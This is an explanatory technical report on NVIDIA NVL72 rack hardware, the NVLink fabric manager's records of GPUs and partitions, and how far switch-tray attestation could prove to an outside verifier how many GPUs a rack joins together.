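# NVLink switch trays and fabric manager software as evidence of how many GPUs a rack joins together

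## The basics of NVLink domains, switch trays and attestation

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many calculations in parallel, and AI developers train and run large models on hundreds or thousands of GPUs at a time. NVLink is the high-bandwidth link through which GPUs from NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips, read and write each other's memory. In NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, NVLink runs through switch trays, which are removable units in the rack that hold NVSwitch chips (which carry NVLink traffic between GPUs), a small management computer and a management controller. An NVLink domain is the full set of GPUs that one fabric of these switches physically joins. The NVL72, NVIDIA's main rack product, has a domain of 72 GPUs.

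The switches and their software need a record of which GPUs are on the fabric to route traffic. This record might also help prove the number of connected GPUs to an outsider, such as a regulator checking an operator's account of its hardware or a customer renting part of a rack. An operator can put a false number on a form, but a statement signed with a key that the operator cannot access is harder to fake, provided that the signature covers the right facts. No such scheme is publicly known to be in operation, though NVIDIA documents several parts that could be used in one.

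### NVLink and the scale-out network

GPUs in a large cluster exchange data over two networks. The first, NVLink, originally connected only the GPUs inside a single server, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, a guide for cluster administrators. Switches then extended it across servers, and in the GB200 NVL72, the first of the 72-GPU racks, it connects all the GPUs in the rack. The second, called the scale-out network, carries traffic between racks over InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers, or over Ethernet.

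Each GPU in a GB200 rack has 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth. Each tray of four GPUs also has four network cards rated at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), one per GPU. NVIDIA's NVLink figure adds both directions together, while network cards are rated in one direction, and a byte is eight bits. In one direction, a GPU therefore has 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over NVLink and 50 GB/s over the scale-out network. Later racks have faster network cards, with 800 Gb/s per GPU in the GB300 NVL72, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, and 1.6 terabits per second in the Vera Rubin NVL72, according to NVIDIA's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* (2026).

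| Rack | NVLink per GPU, one way | Scale-out network per GPU, one way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 18 to 1 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 9 to 1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 9 to 1 |

Cluster operators plan around this gap. NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* recommends setting up Slurm, a common program for assigning jobs to machines, to keep each job inside one NVLink domain by default and spread it further only when it needs more GPUs than the domain has. Mixture-of-experts models probably gain the most from a large domain. They send each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, which may sit on different GPUs, and this creates heavy traffic between all the GPUs.

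NVIDIA's launch post for the rack, *GB200 NVL72 Delivers Trillion-Parameter LLM Training and Real-Time Inference*, claims a 30-fold speedup per GPU over eight-GPU servers of the previous generation when running a 1.8-trillion-parameter model. It is hard to establish how much of that gain comes from the larger domain, because the systems also differ in chip and number format, and NVIDIA labels the results as projections.

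An NVLink domain also doesn't limit the size of a cluster or a job. The reference design in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* groups eight GB200 racks into a unit of 576 GPUs and connects up to 16 such units over InfiniBand. The largest version has 9,216 GPUs in 128 separate NVLink domains, so an accurate reading from one rack's switch trays would account for only 72 of those GPUs.

### Inside an NVL72 rack

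The GB200 NVL72 has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. The *Hardware* chapter of NVIDIA's user guide for its own-brand version of the rack lists the contents of each.

A compute tray holds two Grace processors (NVIDIA's general-purpose CPUs), four Blackwell GPUs, the four network cards, storage drives, and two more cards for storage and management traffic. Each tray runs its own operating system, so the rack looks to most software like 18 computers with four GPUs each.

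A switch tray holds two NVSwitch chips with 72 NVLink ports each and runs its own Linux-based operating system, NVOS. The fabric manager is software that discovers the GPUs, sets the routes between them and can divide them into partitions. It runs on the switch tray, not on the machines that do the AI work, so the record of which GPUs are on the fabric is on different hardware from the workload. NVIDIA's parts list for the tray also includes a management controller "for attestation and recovery" and a separate security component for the tray's processor.

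The rest of the rack consists of power shelves, cooling pipes, two small Ethernet switches that carry only management traffic, and a passive backplane of copper cables. The whole rack draws about 120 kilowatts, or up to 142 in the GB300 version. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A*, a list of terms for the GB300, "NVSwitch" can mean either the whole tray or the chip inside it, so the same rack can be counted as having nine switches or 18.

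The wiring follows a simple rule. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, and one of them goes to each of the 18 switch chips in the rack. NVIDIA gives the same figures for the GB200 and the GB300. The total comes out the same from either end:

- from the GPUs: 72 GPUs × 18 links = 1,296 links
- from the switches: 9 trays × 2 chips × 72 ports = 1,296 ports

The bandwidth figures agree with this count. Each link carries 100 GB/s counting both directions, so 18 links give a GPU its 1.8 TB/s, and 1,296 links give the rack 129.6 TB/s, which NVIDIA rounds to 130 TB/s. DCD's *Nvidia announces liquid cooled GB200 NVL72 system with 72 Blackwell GPUs* reports 5,000 NVLink cables, or roughly four per link, so counting cables would not give the number of links.

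Any two GPUs have 18 parallel routes between them, each passing through a single switch chip. NVIDIA sometimes describes this as a full mesh, or as each GPU connecting directly to every other, but no wire runs from one GPU to another through the backplane.

Every switch chip therefore has a link to every GPU. This matters a good deal for evidence because the ports of any one chip are enough to count every GPU in the domain, though NVIDIA does not present it as a security feature. The other 17 chips provide 17 more counts, which should all agree. If a GPU is missing from just one chip, the most likely cause is a broken link, but if it appears on only nine of the 18, someone should inspect the rack.

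The 72 GPUs use all 1,296 ports, so a 73rd could connect only if another were disconnected. The standard rack also has no sockets at the front for extra NVLink cables. All the NVLink connections run through connectors at the rear of the trays into the cable backplane, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. These limits apply to the design NVIDIA documents, and an operator could build a different one by swapping in other switch trays.

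There is no matching minimum, because a rack can run with trays missing or faulty. For example, the sample output in NVIDIA's administrator guide comes from a cluster with seven healthy NVLink domains, which at 72 GPUs each should have 504 GPUs on 126 compute trays. The monitoring software lists 492 GPUs on 123 trays, so three trays are absent, and it puts one of the 492 in a category for GPUs without NVLink. The name "NVL72" therefore gives the maximum number of GPUs the rack can join, while the number joined on a given day has to come from the fabric.

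### Domain sizes in use and announced

Eight-GPU servers, whose NVLink connections stay inside the chassis, are still on sale. IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026) lists an eight-GPU system, HGX Rubin NVL8, alongside the 72-GPU rack in NVIDIA's newest generation.

For the GB200, NVIDIA supports domains of 36 or 72 GPUs. A domain of 72 can be either the single rack just described or a pair of racks with 36 GPUs and nine switch trays each. The pair is attractive because it draws less power per rack. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 hardware architecture* pointed out that most data centres could not supply or cool 120 kilowatts in one rack.

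The paired version is an exception to the rule that every switch chip links directly to every GPU. According to SemiAnalysis, each chip uses half of its bandwidth for its own rack's backplane and half for the front of the tray, where cables lead to the partner rack. The port count is consistent with this, since each rack's 36 GPUs have 18 links apiece and so need 648 ports, half of the 1,296 on its nine switch trays. Each chip therefore links directly to 36 GPUs, and traffic for the other 36 has to pass through a second chip. The domain still has 72 GPUs, but confirming that count takes readings from both racks and evidence that cables join them. An outsider who saw only one rack's ports would find 36 GPUs and links to other switches.

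The Vera Rubin NVL72, the current generation, keeps the domain at 72 GPUs and doubles each GPU's NVLink bandwidth to 3.6 TB/s. NVIDIA specifies 36 switch chips for the rack. If, as before, each link carries 100 GB/s and one link connects every GPU to every chip, the rack has 2,592 links. In November 2026, Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that the first production shipments were worth nearly $20 billion for the quarter and that racks were already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud.

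The largest NVLink domain that NVIDIA ships as a standard rack product has 72 GPUs. NVIDIA plans a rack with 144, but its date is disputed. *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that NVIDIA presented this rack, Kyber NVL144, at its March 2026 conference, with Rubin Ultra GPUs, seventh-generation NVLink and a 2027 date. In July, SemiAnalysis said that circuit-board problems had pushed Kyber back to 2028 and that NVIDIA had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). A day later, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that NVIDIA denied the delay. The following week Jensen Huang, then chief executive, called the roadmap intact but did not address the Kyber dates, according to *Nvidia's Huang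 vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

NVIDIA has announced Feynman, a generation planned for 2028 that will run NVLink over optical fibre as well as copper. Copper works only over short distances at these speeds, which is a large part of why a domain today fits in a rack or two. With fibre, a domain could extend well beyond that.

A bigger rack will not always mean a bigger NVLink domain, either. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) relays a report by the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo on a rack planned for early 2027 that uses a different chip, the Rubin CPX. The rack would hold 64, 128, 192 or 256 GPUs. NVLink would join only the eight GPUs in each tray, and Ethernet would connect the trays. On those figures, a 256-GPU rack would contain 32 NVLink domains, each with no more GPUs than an ordinary server.

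### What counts as one GPU

The number of GPUs in a machine depends on whether one counts packages or compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA sells a package of two compute dies as one Blackwell GPU. Rubin also has two dies per package. Rubin Ultra will have four, according to Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*.

| Design | GPU packages per NVLink domain | Compute dies per domain | Status in late 2026 |
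|---|---|---|---|
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 | 16 | Launched January 2026 |
| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 144 | In use |
| Two GB200 NVL36 racks | 72 | 144 | Supported configuration |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 144 | Shipping |
| Kyber NVL144 (Rubin Ultra) | 144 | 576 | Announced for 2027; date in dispute |

NVIDIA has named its racks by both die count and package count. It first announced the Vera Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it NVL72, counting packages. The Kyber NVL144 is a different machine with twice as many packages, and it has also been called NVL576, based on its die count.

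The number 576 is also easy to misread, because it is used for three unrelated things. It is the number of dies in the planned Kyber rack. It is also the number of GPUs in eight GB200 racks, which form eight NVLink domains and which InfiniBand joins into one unit of NVIDIA's reference cluster. Finally, it is the number of GPUs in the largest single domain that NVIDIA says fifth-generation NVLink can support, which is a limit of the technology and not a rack that customers can order by that name. In the developer-forum thread on *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 Delivers Trillion-Parameter LLM Training and Real-Time Inference*, a reply said that a domain this large might need a second layer of switches and that a reference design would follow closer to shipping.

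On present hardware, the package is the natural unit for counting GPUs from fabric evidence. NVIDIA's switch software shows 72 GPUs in the default partition of a GB200 rack, which matches the number of packages rather than the 144 dies. A rule or contract would still have to say which unit it means, because a threshold of 100 GPUs per domain would cover an NVL72 only if each die counted as a GPU.

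### How attestation works

So far the GPU count has been based on NVIDIA's manuals and what an administrator's screen shows. An outsider can't rely on either, because the administrator works for the party under scrutiny. The usual remedy is attestation, a signed report of a device's identity and state that another party can check remotely.

Attestation depends on preparation at the factory, where the manufacturer puts a private key into a protected component of the device, called the root of trust, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the device starts, it computes a cryptographic hash of each piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. The hashes of firmware, software and settings in the attestation report are called measurements.

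Suppose now that a regulator checks one device in this way. The regulator is the verifier.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. The device puts the nonce and its measurements into a report, and the root of trust signs the report with the private key.
3. The device returns the report, the signature and its certificate.
4. The verifier confirms that the certificate leads back to the manufacturer, that the signature matches the report, that the nonce is the one just sent, and that each measurement equals the value expected for approved firmware.

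Each of the four checks in the last step blocks a different trick. Without the certificate, any computer could make up a key and sign with it. Without the signature, the operator could edit the report before sending it. The nonce prevents the operator from saving a good report, changing the firmware and then sending the old report again. Without a list of expected values, the measurements are long numbers that nobody can interpret.

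NVIDIA's racks use standard versions of these parts, and NVIDIA's rack attestation glossary names them. SPDM is a standard set of messages for asking a device for its certificates and measurements. A TPM, or Trusted Platform Module, is a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. The expected values can come in a format called CoRIM, and a public NVIDIA web service supplies the certificates. A root of trust may be inside a chip or external to it. Having these parts does not determine what a switch tray signs in its report, so that needs closer inspection.

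### Genuine, unmodified, connected

A successful attestation check can seem to prove more than it does, because it is easy to confuse three claims: that the device is genuine, that its software is as expected, and that it is connected to certain other devices.

The certificate and signature are evidence that the device is genuine. They show that a key certified by the manufacturer was used in the exchange, but they don't prove the device is genuine if somebody has extracted that key from its chip. The measurements show which code the device loaded, but not that the code is free of flaws an attacker could exploit after start-up.

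Neither shows whether a GPU is connected to others. The report in the example contains a nonce and some hashes, and it would be the same if the device stood alone on a laboratory bench. Valid reports from 72 different GPUs are equally consistent with one full NVL72 rack, nine separate eight-GPU servers, or 72 GPUs in 72 buildings whose reports the operator has collected and forwarded in a single bundle. The verifier learns that at least 72 genuine GPUs exist and responded, but not whether any NVLink cables connect them or whether there are more GPUs that nobody queried.

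To support the claim that devices are connected, the signed content has to include information about the far end of each link. This could be the identities a device reads from its neighbours, or a table of GPUs compiled by switch software whose own measurement the verifier has checked. A one-rack NVL72 has 1,296 such links, each with a GPU at one end and a switch chip at the other, so both devices could report on the link.

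## How the fabric manager finds GPUs and divides them into partitions

The NVL72 switch software's record of GPUs also lists each GPU's partition. Some entries come from the hardware, some from configuration settings and some from an administrator's commands, so an outsider shouldn't trust them all equally.

### Fabric Manager in a server and in a rack

Fabric Manager began as software for single servers. NVIDIA's guide (2019, since extended to Blackwell servers) describes a background program that runs under Linux on the server, joins the server's GPUs into one memory fabric, and monitors the links for errors. Anyone with administrator rights on the server can stop it with a single command.

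Blackwell servers have a second program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand switches. The subnet manager writes the routing tables in the switch chips. Fabric Manager sets up the routes on the GPU side and handles requests to change partitions.

In an NVL72, both programs have counterparts in an application called the NMX-Controller, which contains a subnet manager and a global fabric manager, according to NVIDIA's *NMX-Controller*. NVIDIA's *Cluster Management* describes the application as running on the CPU of one switch tray, while the other eight trays carry traffic without running it. The tray that runs the controller is the leader, usually the first switch in the rack, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*.

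Where Fabric Manager runs matters most when a customer rents the hardware. A customer with full control of an eight-GPU server can also control Fabric Manager, unless the operator runs it in a separate virtual machine. In an NVL72, Fabric Manager runs on the switch tray, and full control of the compute trays doesn't give a customer a login there. The operator controls the software in both designs, so moving it to the switch tray does little to help a regulator who doubts the operator.

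### From power-on to a working domain

Before the NMX-Controller looks for any hardware, an administrator chooses a topology, which sets the expected number of trays, GPUs and links. NVIDIA's *gRPC API*, the reference for the controller's programming interface, lists five topologies for the GB200, covering 36 GPUs in one rack, 72 in one rack and 72 across two. The controller also needs a domain UUID, a unique identifier for the NVLink domain, and waits indefinitely until it has one. The UUID therefore seems to come from configuration, unlike a serial number built into the hardware.

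The global fabric manager then discovers the switches and GPUs on the fabric and compares them with the topology. If it finds more or fewer racks than the topology specifies, it reports an error and does not bring the domain into service. A controller set up for one rack should therefore not run a domain that has grown to two, although an administrator could get around this by choosing the two-rack topology. For paired racks, the software also checks the cables between them. If a cable is in the wrong place, the controller rejects all partition changes until someone fixes it, according to NVIDIA's GB200 partition guide (2025).

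A rack can start without an error even if every compute slot is empty, and the controller will detect the GPUs whenever someone inserts the trays.

A GPU must be discovered and belong to a partition before it can use NVLink. Normally, the controller creates a default partition at start-up and adds each GPU to it as the GPU appears. If an administrator turns this off, no GPU in the rack can reach another over NVLink until the administrator creates a partition by hand.

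With the standard settings, the fabric manager stops adding GPUs to partitions automatically once it receives the first request to create, change or delete a partition. Any GPU that appears afterwards belongs to no partition until an administrator adds it to one. The partitions can therefore contain fewer GPUs than the fabric does, even in an honestly run rack.

Once discovery and configuration finish, the controller reports its state as "configured" and accepts partition requests. It can then stop and restart without interrupting jobs, presumably because the routes are already in the switches and GPUs. When it restarts, it recovers the partitions from data saved on the leader tray. In the software that NVIDIA described in July 2025, a controller started on a different switch tray could not rebuild its configuration from that data. An administrator can change one setting to erase the saved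 data at the next start.

### What the controller records

The controller's programming interface gives access to a detailed description of the domain. The main entries, and where each one comes from, are:

| Entry | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Domain UUID | One identifier for the whole NVLink domain | Configuration |
| Chassis serial number | 13 characters identifying the rack | A memory chip on a cable cartridge in the backplane |
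| Location | Rack, slot, computer within the tray, and GPU or switch chip | Discovery, plus a mapping of racks to serial numbers that an administrator can supply |
| GPU identifier (UID) | A 64-bit number, unique to the GPU | The factory |
| Ports | The number on each device, with the device and port at the far end of each link | Discovery |
| Health | Whether each GPU, switch and partition is working | Link and device status |
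| Partition membership | The partition for each GPU, or zero if it has none | The default partition or an administrator's commands |

The port entries are the closest thing here to evidence of physical connections, because each one identifies the device at the other end. The interface also lists the links expected from the topology separately from those the controller has found. For a complete one-rack NVL72, both lists should contain the 1,296 links between GPUs and switch chips. Unexpected links have their own category, which NVIDIA uses to find misplaced cables between racks.

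Some other figures that look like counts of installed GPUs are maximums. A request for the domain's properties returns the maximum numbers from the topology, which stay the same even if half the trays are missing. The "number of GPUs" for a compute tray is also the expected maximum.

A partition's reported size can also be misleading. An administrator can define a partition by GPU identifier or by location. If it is defined by location, its reported size is the number of locations listed, and NVIDIA allows the list to include slots where no GPU has appeared yet. A partition could therefore have a reported size of 36 GPUs while some of its slots are empty.

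The list of individual GPUs is more reliable. It shows an identifier of zero for any GPU that the controller hasn't found, so the number of non-zero identifiers is the number of GPUs found. A reader also needs to check each GPU's health, because a partition's health rating doesn't change when a GPU or an entire compute tray fails.

### How the domain and partition appear on compute trays

Software on the compute trays can identify a GPU's NVLink domain and partition without logging in to a switch. Each GPU reports a cluster UUID, which corresponds to its domain, and a clique ID, which corresponds to its partition. An administrator can read the clique ID with `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's standard command-line tool for GPUs, or see both values for a whole rack in NVIDIA's cluster management software. According to NVIDIA, all the GPUs in an NVL72 report the same cluster UUID, even after the operator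 divides the rack into partitions.

The compute trays also report each GPU's factory identifier, which is the same number that the switch tray lists. `nvidia-smi` prints it in hexadecimal and the switch software prints it in decimal, but someone with access to both kinds of tray can still compare the two lists GPU by GPU.

NVIDIA's administrator guide prints the identifiers for all 18 compute trays in one rack. Seventeen trays have the same cluster UUID, but the third tray has a different one, even though the switch tray had listed all 72 GPUs in a single default partition. NVIDIA doesn't explain the mismatch, which could be a leftover setting or a mistake in the guide. Counting matching UUIDs without checking the partition list would suggest one domain of 68 GPUs and another of four.

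Job schedulers also use these identifiers, but not all schedulers update automatically. Run:ai, NVIDIA's scheduling software, reads the cluster UUID and clique ID from a label on each compute tray. NVIDIA's standard configuration for Slurm treats the whole rack as one block until an administrator defines smaller groups. A Slurm configuration file could therefore still list 18 trays as one block after the operator has split the rack.

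### Splitting 72 GPUs into 64 and eight

Suppose an operator wants to give 64 GPUs to one customer and eight to another, which takes 16 compute trays and two. NVIDIA's worked example divides a rack into halves of 36, but the same commands work for an uneven split:

1. The administrator pauses the jobs on the rack, logs in to the leader switch tray and checks that the default partition contains 72 healthy GPUs.
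2. The administrator deletes the default partition. All 72 GPUs now belong to no partition.
3. The administrator creates partitions 1 and 2, both empty.
4. The administrator adds 64 GPUs to partition 1 and eight to partition 2. The controller sets up the routes for each group.
5. The administrator resets all 72 GPUs, or reboots the compute trays, so that the GPUs pick up their new partition IDs.

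The switch tray's command line adds only one GPU at a time, so steps 2 to 4 take 75 commands. Management software can do the same work with three requests through gRPC, a common system for programs to call each other over a network. One request deletes the old partition, and the other two each create a new partition with a full list of its GPUs.

The administrator also has to share out the fabric's 1,024 multicast groups, which GPUs use to send the same data to several others at once. NVIDIA suggests a formula for a partition of N GPUs, where the half-brackets mean rounding down:

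groups = 4 × ⌊3.55 × N⌋

This gives 908 groups for 64 GPUs and 112 for eight, a total of 1,020. The default partition holds all 1,024 groups, so NVIDIA tells administrators to delete it before creating new partitions that need any.

Running jobs have to stop for this procedure. NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts workloads and recommends a maintenance window, and step 5 also resets every GPU. An operator might be able to keep 64 GPUs working by leaving them in the default partition and moving only the other eight, much as NVIDIA's repair procedure removes a faulty tray from a running partition. But the eight GPUs would then have no multicast groups, and NVIDIA advises against running default and administrator-made partitions together except for maintenance.

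The compute trays can show the wrong partition until the reset. In NVIDIA's example, the GPUs on one tray reported four different clique IDs, such as 553811970, that matched neither the old partition nor the new ones. Another tray still reported 32766, the number of the default partition, which the administrator had already deleted.

After the reset, the split has these effects:

| | Before | After |
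|---|---|---|
| GPUs with NVLink cabling to the switches | 72 | 72 |
| Links between GPUs and switch chips | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Cluster UUID | One for the rack | Unchanged |
| Partitions | One of 72 GPUs | One of 64 and one of eight |
| Clique ID | 32766 on all GPUs | 1 on 64 GPUs, 2 on eight |

Partitioning changes settings in software without moving cables, so the physical domain and the partition need different evidence. If a 72-GPU domain has a 64-GPU partition, the other eight GPUs are still connected to the same switches, and the operator could add them back in the next maintenance window. The partition's size therefore doesn't show the domain's size. Likewise, evidence of 72 GPUs on the fabric doesn't show that all 72 can currently exchange data over NVLink. The domain's size has to be determined from the links, and the partition from the current settings, which show it only as of the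 time they were read.

### How partitions isolate GPUs

NVIDIA describes a partition as a hardware isolation boundary. The GPUs and switches enforce it, but they rely on routes and addresses from the control software. To read another GPU's memory over NVLink, a GPU needs an address for that memory and a route to it. The software provides these only for GPUs in the same partition, so a request from the group of 64 cannot reach the group of eight. Each GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, and no partition can extend beyond its NVLink domain.

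A GPU can keep some old routing information when it moves to a new partition. NVIDIA recommends resetting the GPU, which clears its memory and old routes and makes the fabric manager discover it again. The controller doesn't enforce the reset, as the stale clique IDs in the example show, so its table can be up to date while a GPU still has earlier settings.

The isolation also covers only NVLink. The two groups can still exchange data over the scale-out network or shared storage if the operator allows it, so separate partitions do not prove that the GPUs are running separate jobs.

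### Memory sharing within a partition

Each compute tray runs its own operating system, so GPUs in one partition need additional software, called IMEX, to share memory between trays. A program on one tray exports part of a GPU's memory, and a program on another tray imports it. NVIDIA says IMEX applies access controls to every such operation.

The trays that can share memory in this way form an IMEX domain. Each tray has a list of the others' network addresses. The IMEX services compare their lists when they start, and fail if the lists differ. NVIDIA's *Deployment Models* describes IMEX domains that cover a whole NVLink domain or one partition. Operators can also set up smaller domains. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provides a script that sets up IMEX on only the machines in one job.

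One job in the 64-GPU partition might use an IMEX domain of eight trays with 32 GPUs. A customer could describe its system as 72, 64 or 32 GPUs, depending on whether it meant the NVLink domain, the partition or the IMEX domain. IMEX settings are on the compute trays and can change with each job, so a signed copy of the switch tray's partition table wouldn't include them.

NVIDIA tells administrators that they may not need NVLink partitions, because the scheduler and IMEX often separate users well enough. A rack that several users share could therefore still have a single default partition of 72 GPUs, so an outsider can't always tell from the partitions whether a rack has one user or several.

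### Who can change the records

NVIDIA's partition guide divides users into administrators, who allocate partitions, and tenants, who run jobs in them. The operator is normally the administrator. It controls the logins to the switch trays and can choose the topology, change the partitions or reset the controller to its factory state.

Cloud customers may have some indirect control over partitions. NVIDIA Infra Controller, a program for data-centre operators, lets tenants create "logical partitions" and assign their rented GPUs to them, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*. The program then sends the necessary changes to the NMX-Controller. If a logical partition includes GPUs in several racks, the software creates a separate NVLink partition in each rack. GPUs in different racks still can't share memory, so a logical partition can contain more GPUs than any NVLink domain it uses.

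The Infra Controller also compares its own records with those on the switch trays. By default it checks every minute, skipping racks where its own records haven't changed, and fully checks each rack every ten minutes. If an administrator changed a partition directly on a switch tray, the operator's main database could be wrong for about ten minutes.

Besides changing the partition table, an administrator with root access can run their own code on the switch tray, the computer that holds the record of GPUs. Root is the Linux account with full control of the machine, and the administrator in NVIDIA's examples is logged in to the tray as root. The guide's instructions for batch changes include downloading a program from the internet, installing it on the tray and using it to send unencrypted requests to the controller. The only identification in each request is a name that the sender chooses.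 A signed measurement of the tray's software might reveal the administrator's code, if the measurement covered it.

NVIDIA documents no signature on the records. The controller's replies include the domain UUID, the software version and a success or failure code, but the API reference lists no field for a signature or a verifier's nonce. The connection can use TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites, and can require certificates from both ends. TLS lets management software check that it has reached the right controller and that nobody altered the reply on the way. But it doesn't produce a signed copy that the software could pass to a regulator, and the operator installs the certificates.

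## What a switch tray signs about itself today

A GB200 switch tray signs reports on its firmware and the first stages of its start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*. An outsider can use these reports to check that the tray is genuine and started with approved code. The reports don't give the number of GPUs on the fabric or the partitions those GPUs belong to, and NVIDIA documents no signature on the controller's records.

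### The signers on a switch tray

NVIDIA lists five kinds of "attesting entity" on the tray. Four are external roots of trust that each report on another chip's firmware. The fifth is the TPM connected to the tray's CPU.

| Signer | What its report covers | Type of report |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller's root of trust | The management controller's firmware image | SPDM measurements |
| FPGA's root of trust | The FPGA's bitstream | SPDM measurements |
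| CPU's root of trust | The CPU's UEFI firmware | SPDM measurements |
| NVSwitch chip's root of trust | The NVSwitch firmware image | SPDM measurements |
| TPM | The NVOS bootloaders and UEFI settings | TPM quote |

The management controller is a small computer that lets an operator monitor and restart the tray remotely. An FPGA is a chip whose circuit layout comes from a file called a bitstream. UEFI is the firmware that starts the CPU and runs the bootloaders, which load NVOS, the tray's operating system.

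All five use SHA-384 hashes and ECDSA P-384 signatures, both common standards.

The table has one row for NVSwitch firmware, but a tray has two NVSwitch chips, each with its own root of trust. Each tray therefore has six signers, and a regulator that wanted to check every signer in a nine-tray rack would need 54 signed reports.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to check the firmware on one NVSwitch chip.

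1. The regulator picks a fresh 256-bit nonce.
2. Someone with a login to the tray's management controller sends it the nonce through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. The request also asks for all available measurements and specifies certificate slot 0, which holds NVIDIA's certificates.
3. The management controller passes the request to the chip's root of trust as an SPDM message, which travels over MCTP, a standard for communication between components inside a machine.
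4. The root of trust signs its measurements together with the nonce.
5. The requester checks the status of the task until the result is ready, then downloads the signed measurements and the certificate chain and sends both to the regulator.
6. The regulator checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware release.

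An administrator can get the same reports from NVOS through NVUE, the switch's own management interface. NVIDIA's *SPDM Commands* gives a typed command and a web request for each step. The nonce is optional in NVUE, and the management controller generates one if the requester leaves it out. A regulator should reject a report whose nonce the controller generated, because the report might be old.

### Comparing the report with expected values

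Each external root of trust returns 64 measurements, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*. In the current layout, 24 of them are unused or reserved. NVIDIA publishes expected values for another 28, which include:

- hashes of the component's firmware and of the root of trust's own firmware
- hashes of the keys that can approve new firmware
- the state of fuses that block outdated firmware and revoked keys
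- a record of any debug tokens, which unlock functions meant for testing.

The remaining 12 measurements are specific to one device or give background information, such as serial numbers, build dates and boot status. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no expected value. A regulator would do better to keep the serial number, because it helps distinguish nine trays from one tray queried nine times.

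The expected values come in a Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a format for publishing such lists that the IETF is drafting as an internet standard. An IETF wiki page decodes the CoRIM for one NVIDIA network card. The five values in that CoRIM are a format version and four hashes.

A switch tray's firmware comes in three update packages, according to NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*. Each package has its own signed CoRIM, a list of reference measurements with a separate section for every type of component in the package. One section covers both NVSwitch chips, since they should run the same firmware.

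A tray that hasn't been tampered with can briefly fail the comparison after a firmware update. Each component stores two copies of its firmware, and the expected values apply only when the copies match. The tray takes a few minutes to overwrite the old copy, so a report from that period contains two different hashes. A regulator would want to repeat a failed check before treating it as a sign of tampering.

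It isn't clear whether an outsider can download the tray's expected values. NVIDIA runs a public service for CoRIMs, but its *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists only network cards and network processors as covered by the service. The tray's values come with its firmware releases, so a regulator might have to get them directly from NVIDIA or from the operator. The operator couldn't edit the file without breaking NVIDIA's signature, but it could supply the file for an outdated release with known flaws.

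NVIDIA says it both endorses the devices and provides the expected values. A regulator can write its own software to check devices against those values, but it still has to trust NVIDIA for the keys and the list of approved firmware.

### What the TPM covers

The TPM reports on how the tray's CPU started. It has a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each of which combines the hashes of several items into one value. As each item loads, the TPM updates the register:

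new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the item)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The result depends on every item and their order. The boot registers reset only when the tray restarts. Software that loads later can add to a register but can't restore an earlier value.

A TPM quote is a signed copy of chosen registers and a nonce. The TPM signs it with the Initial Attestation Key, which NVIDIA sets up in the TPM before shipping the tray. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes a chain of certificates from NVIDIA's root authority, through an authority for TPMs and one for the factory, to this key. The TPM also has an Endorsement Key, certified by the TPM's manufacturer. That key helps prove possession of a particular TPM, but it can't sign quotes because it can only decrypt.

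NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists eight registers and publishes expected values for two of them:

| Register | Contents | Expected value published? |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | Core UEFI firmware and built-in drivers | Yes |
| PCR 1 | Platform configuration | No |
| PCR 2 | Other UEFI drivers and applications | No |
| PCR 3 | Settings and data for those drivers and applications | No |
| PCR 4 | Bootloaders | No |
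| PCR 5 | Boot manager settings and the disk's partition table | No |
| PCR 6 | Manufacturer-specific data | No |
| PCR 7 | Secure Boot policy and the authority used to check boot code | Yes |

The partition table that PCR 5 covers describes how the tray's disk is divided. It has no connection to NVLink partitions, though someone searching NVIDIA's documents for signed partition data could confuse the two.

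The bootloaders also have weaker coverage than the list of attesting entities suggests. Their hashes go into PCR 4, which the TPM will sign, but NVIDIA publishes no reference value to compare it with. PCR 7 partly makes up for this, because Secure Boot refuses to run boot code that lacks an approved signature. The expected value in PCR 7 is therefore evidence that the bootloaders came from an approved source, though it doesn't show which version ran. A regulator could also compare PCR 4 with the value from a tray it had set up itself with the same software.

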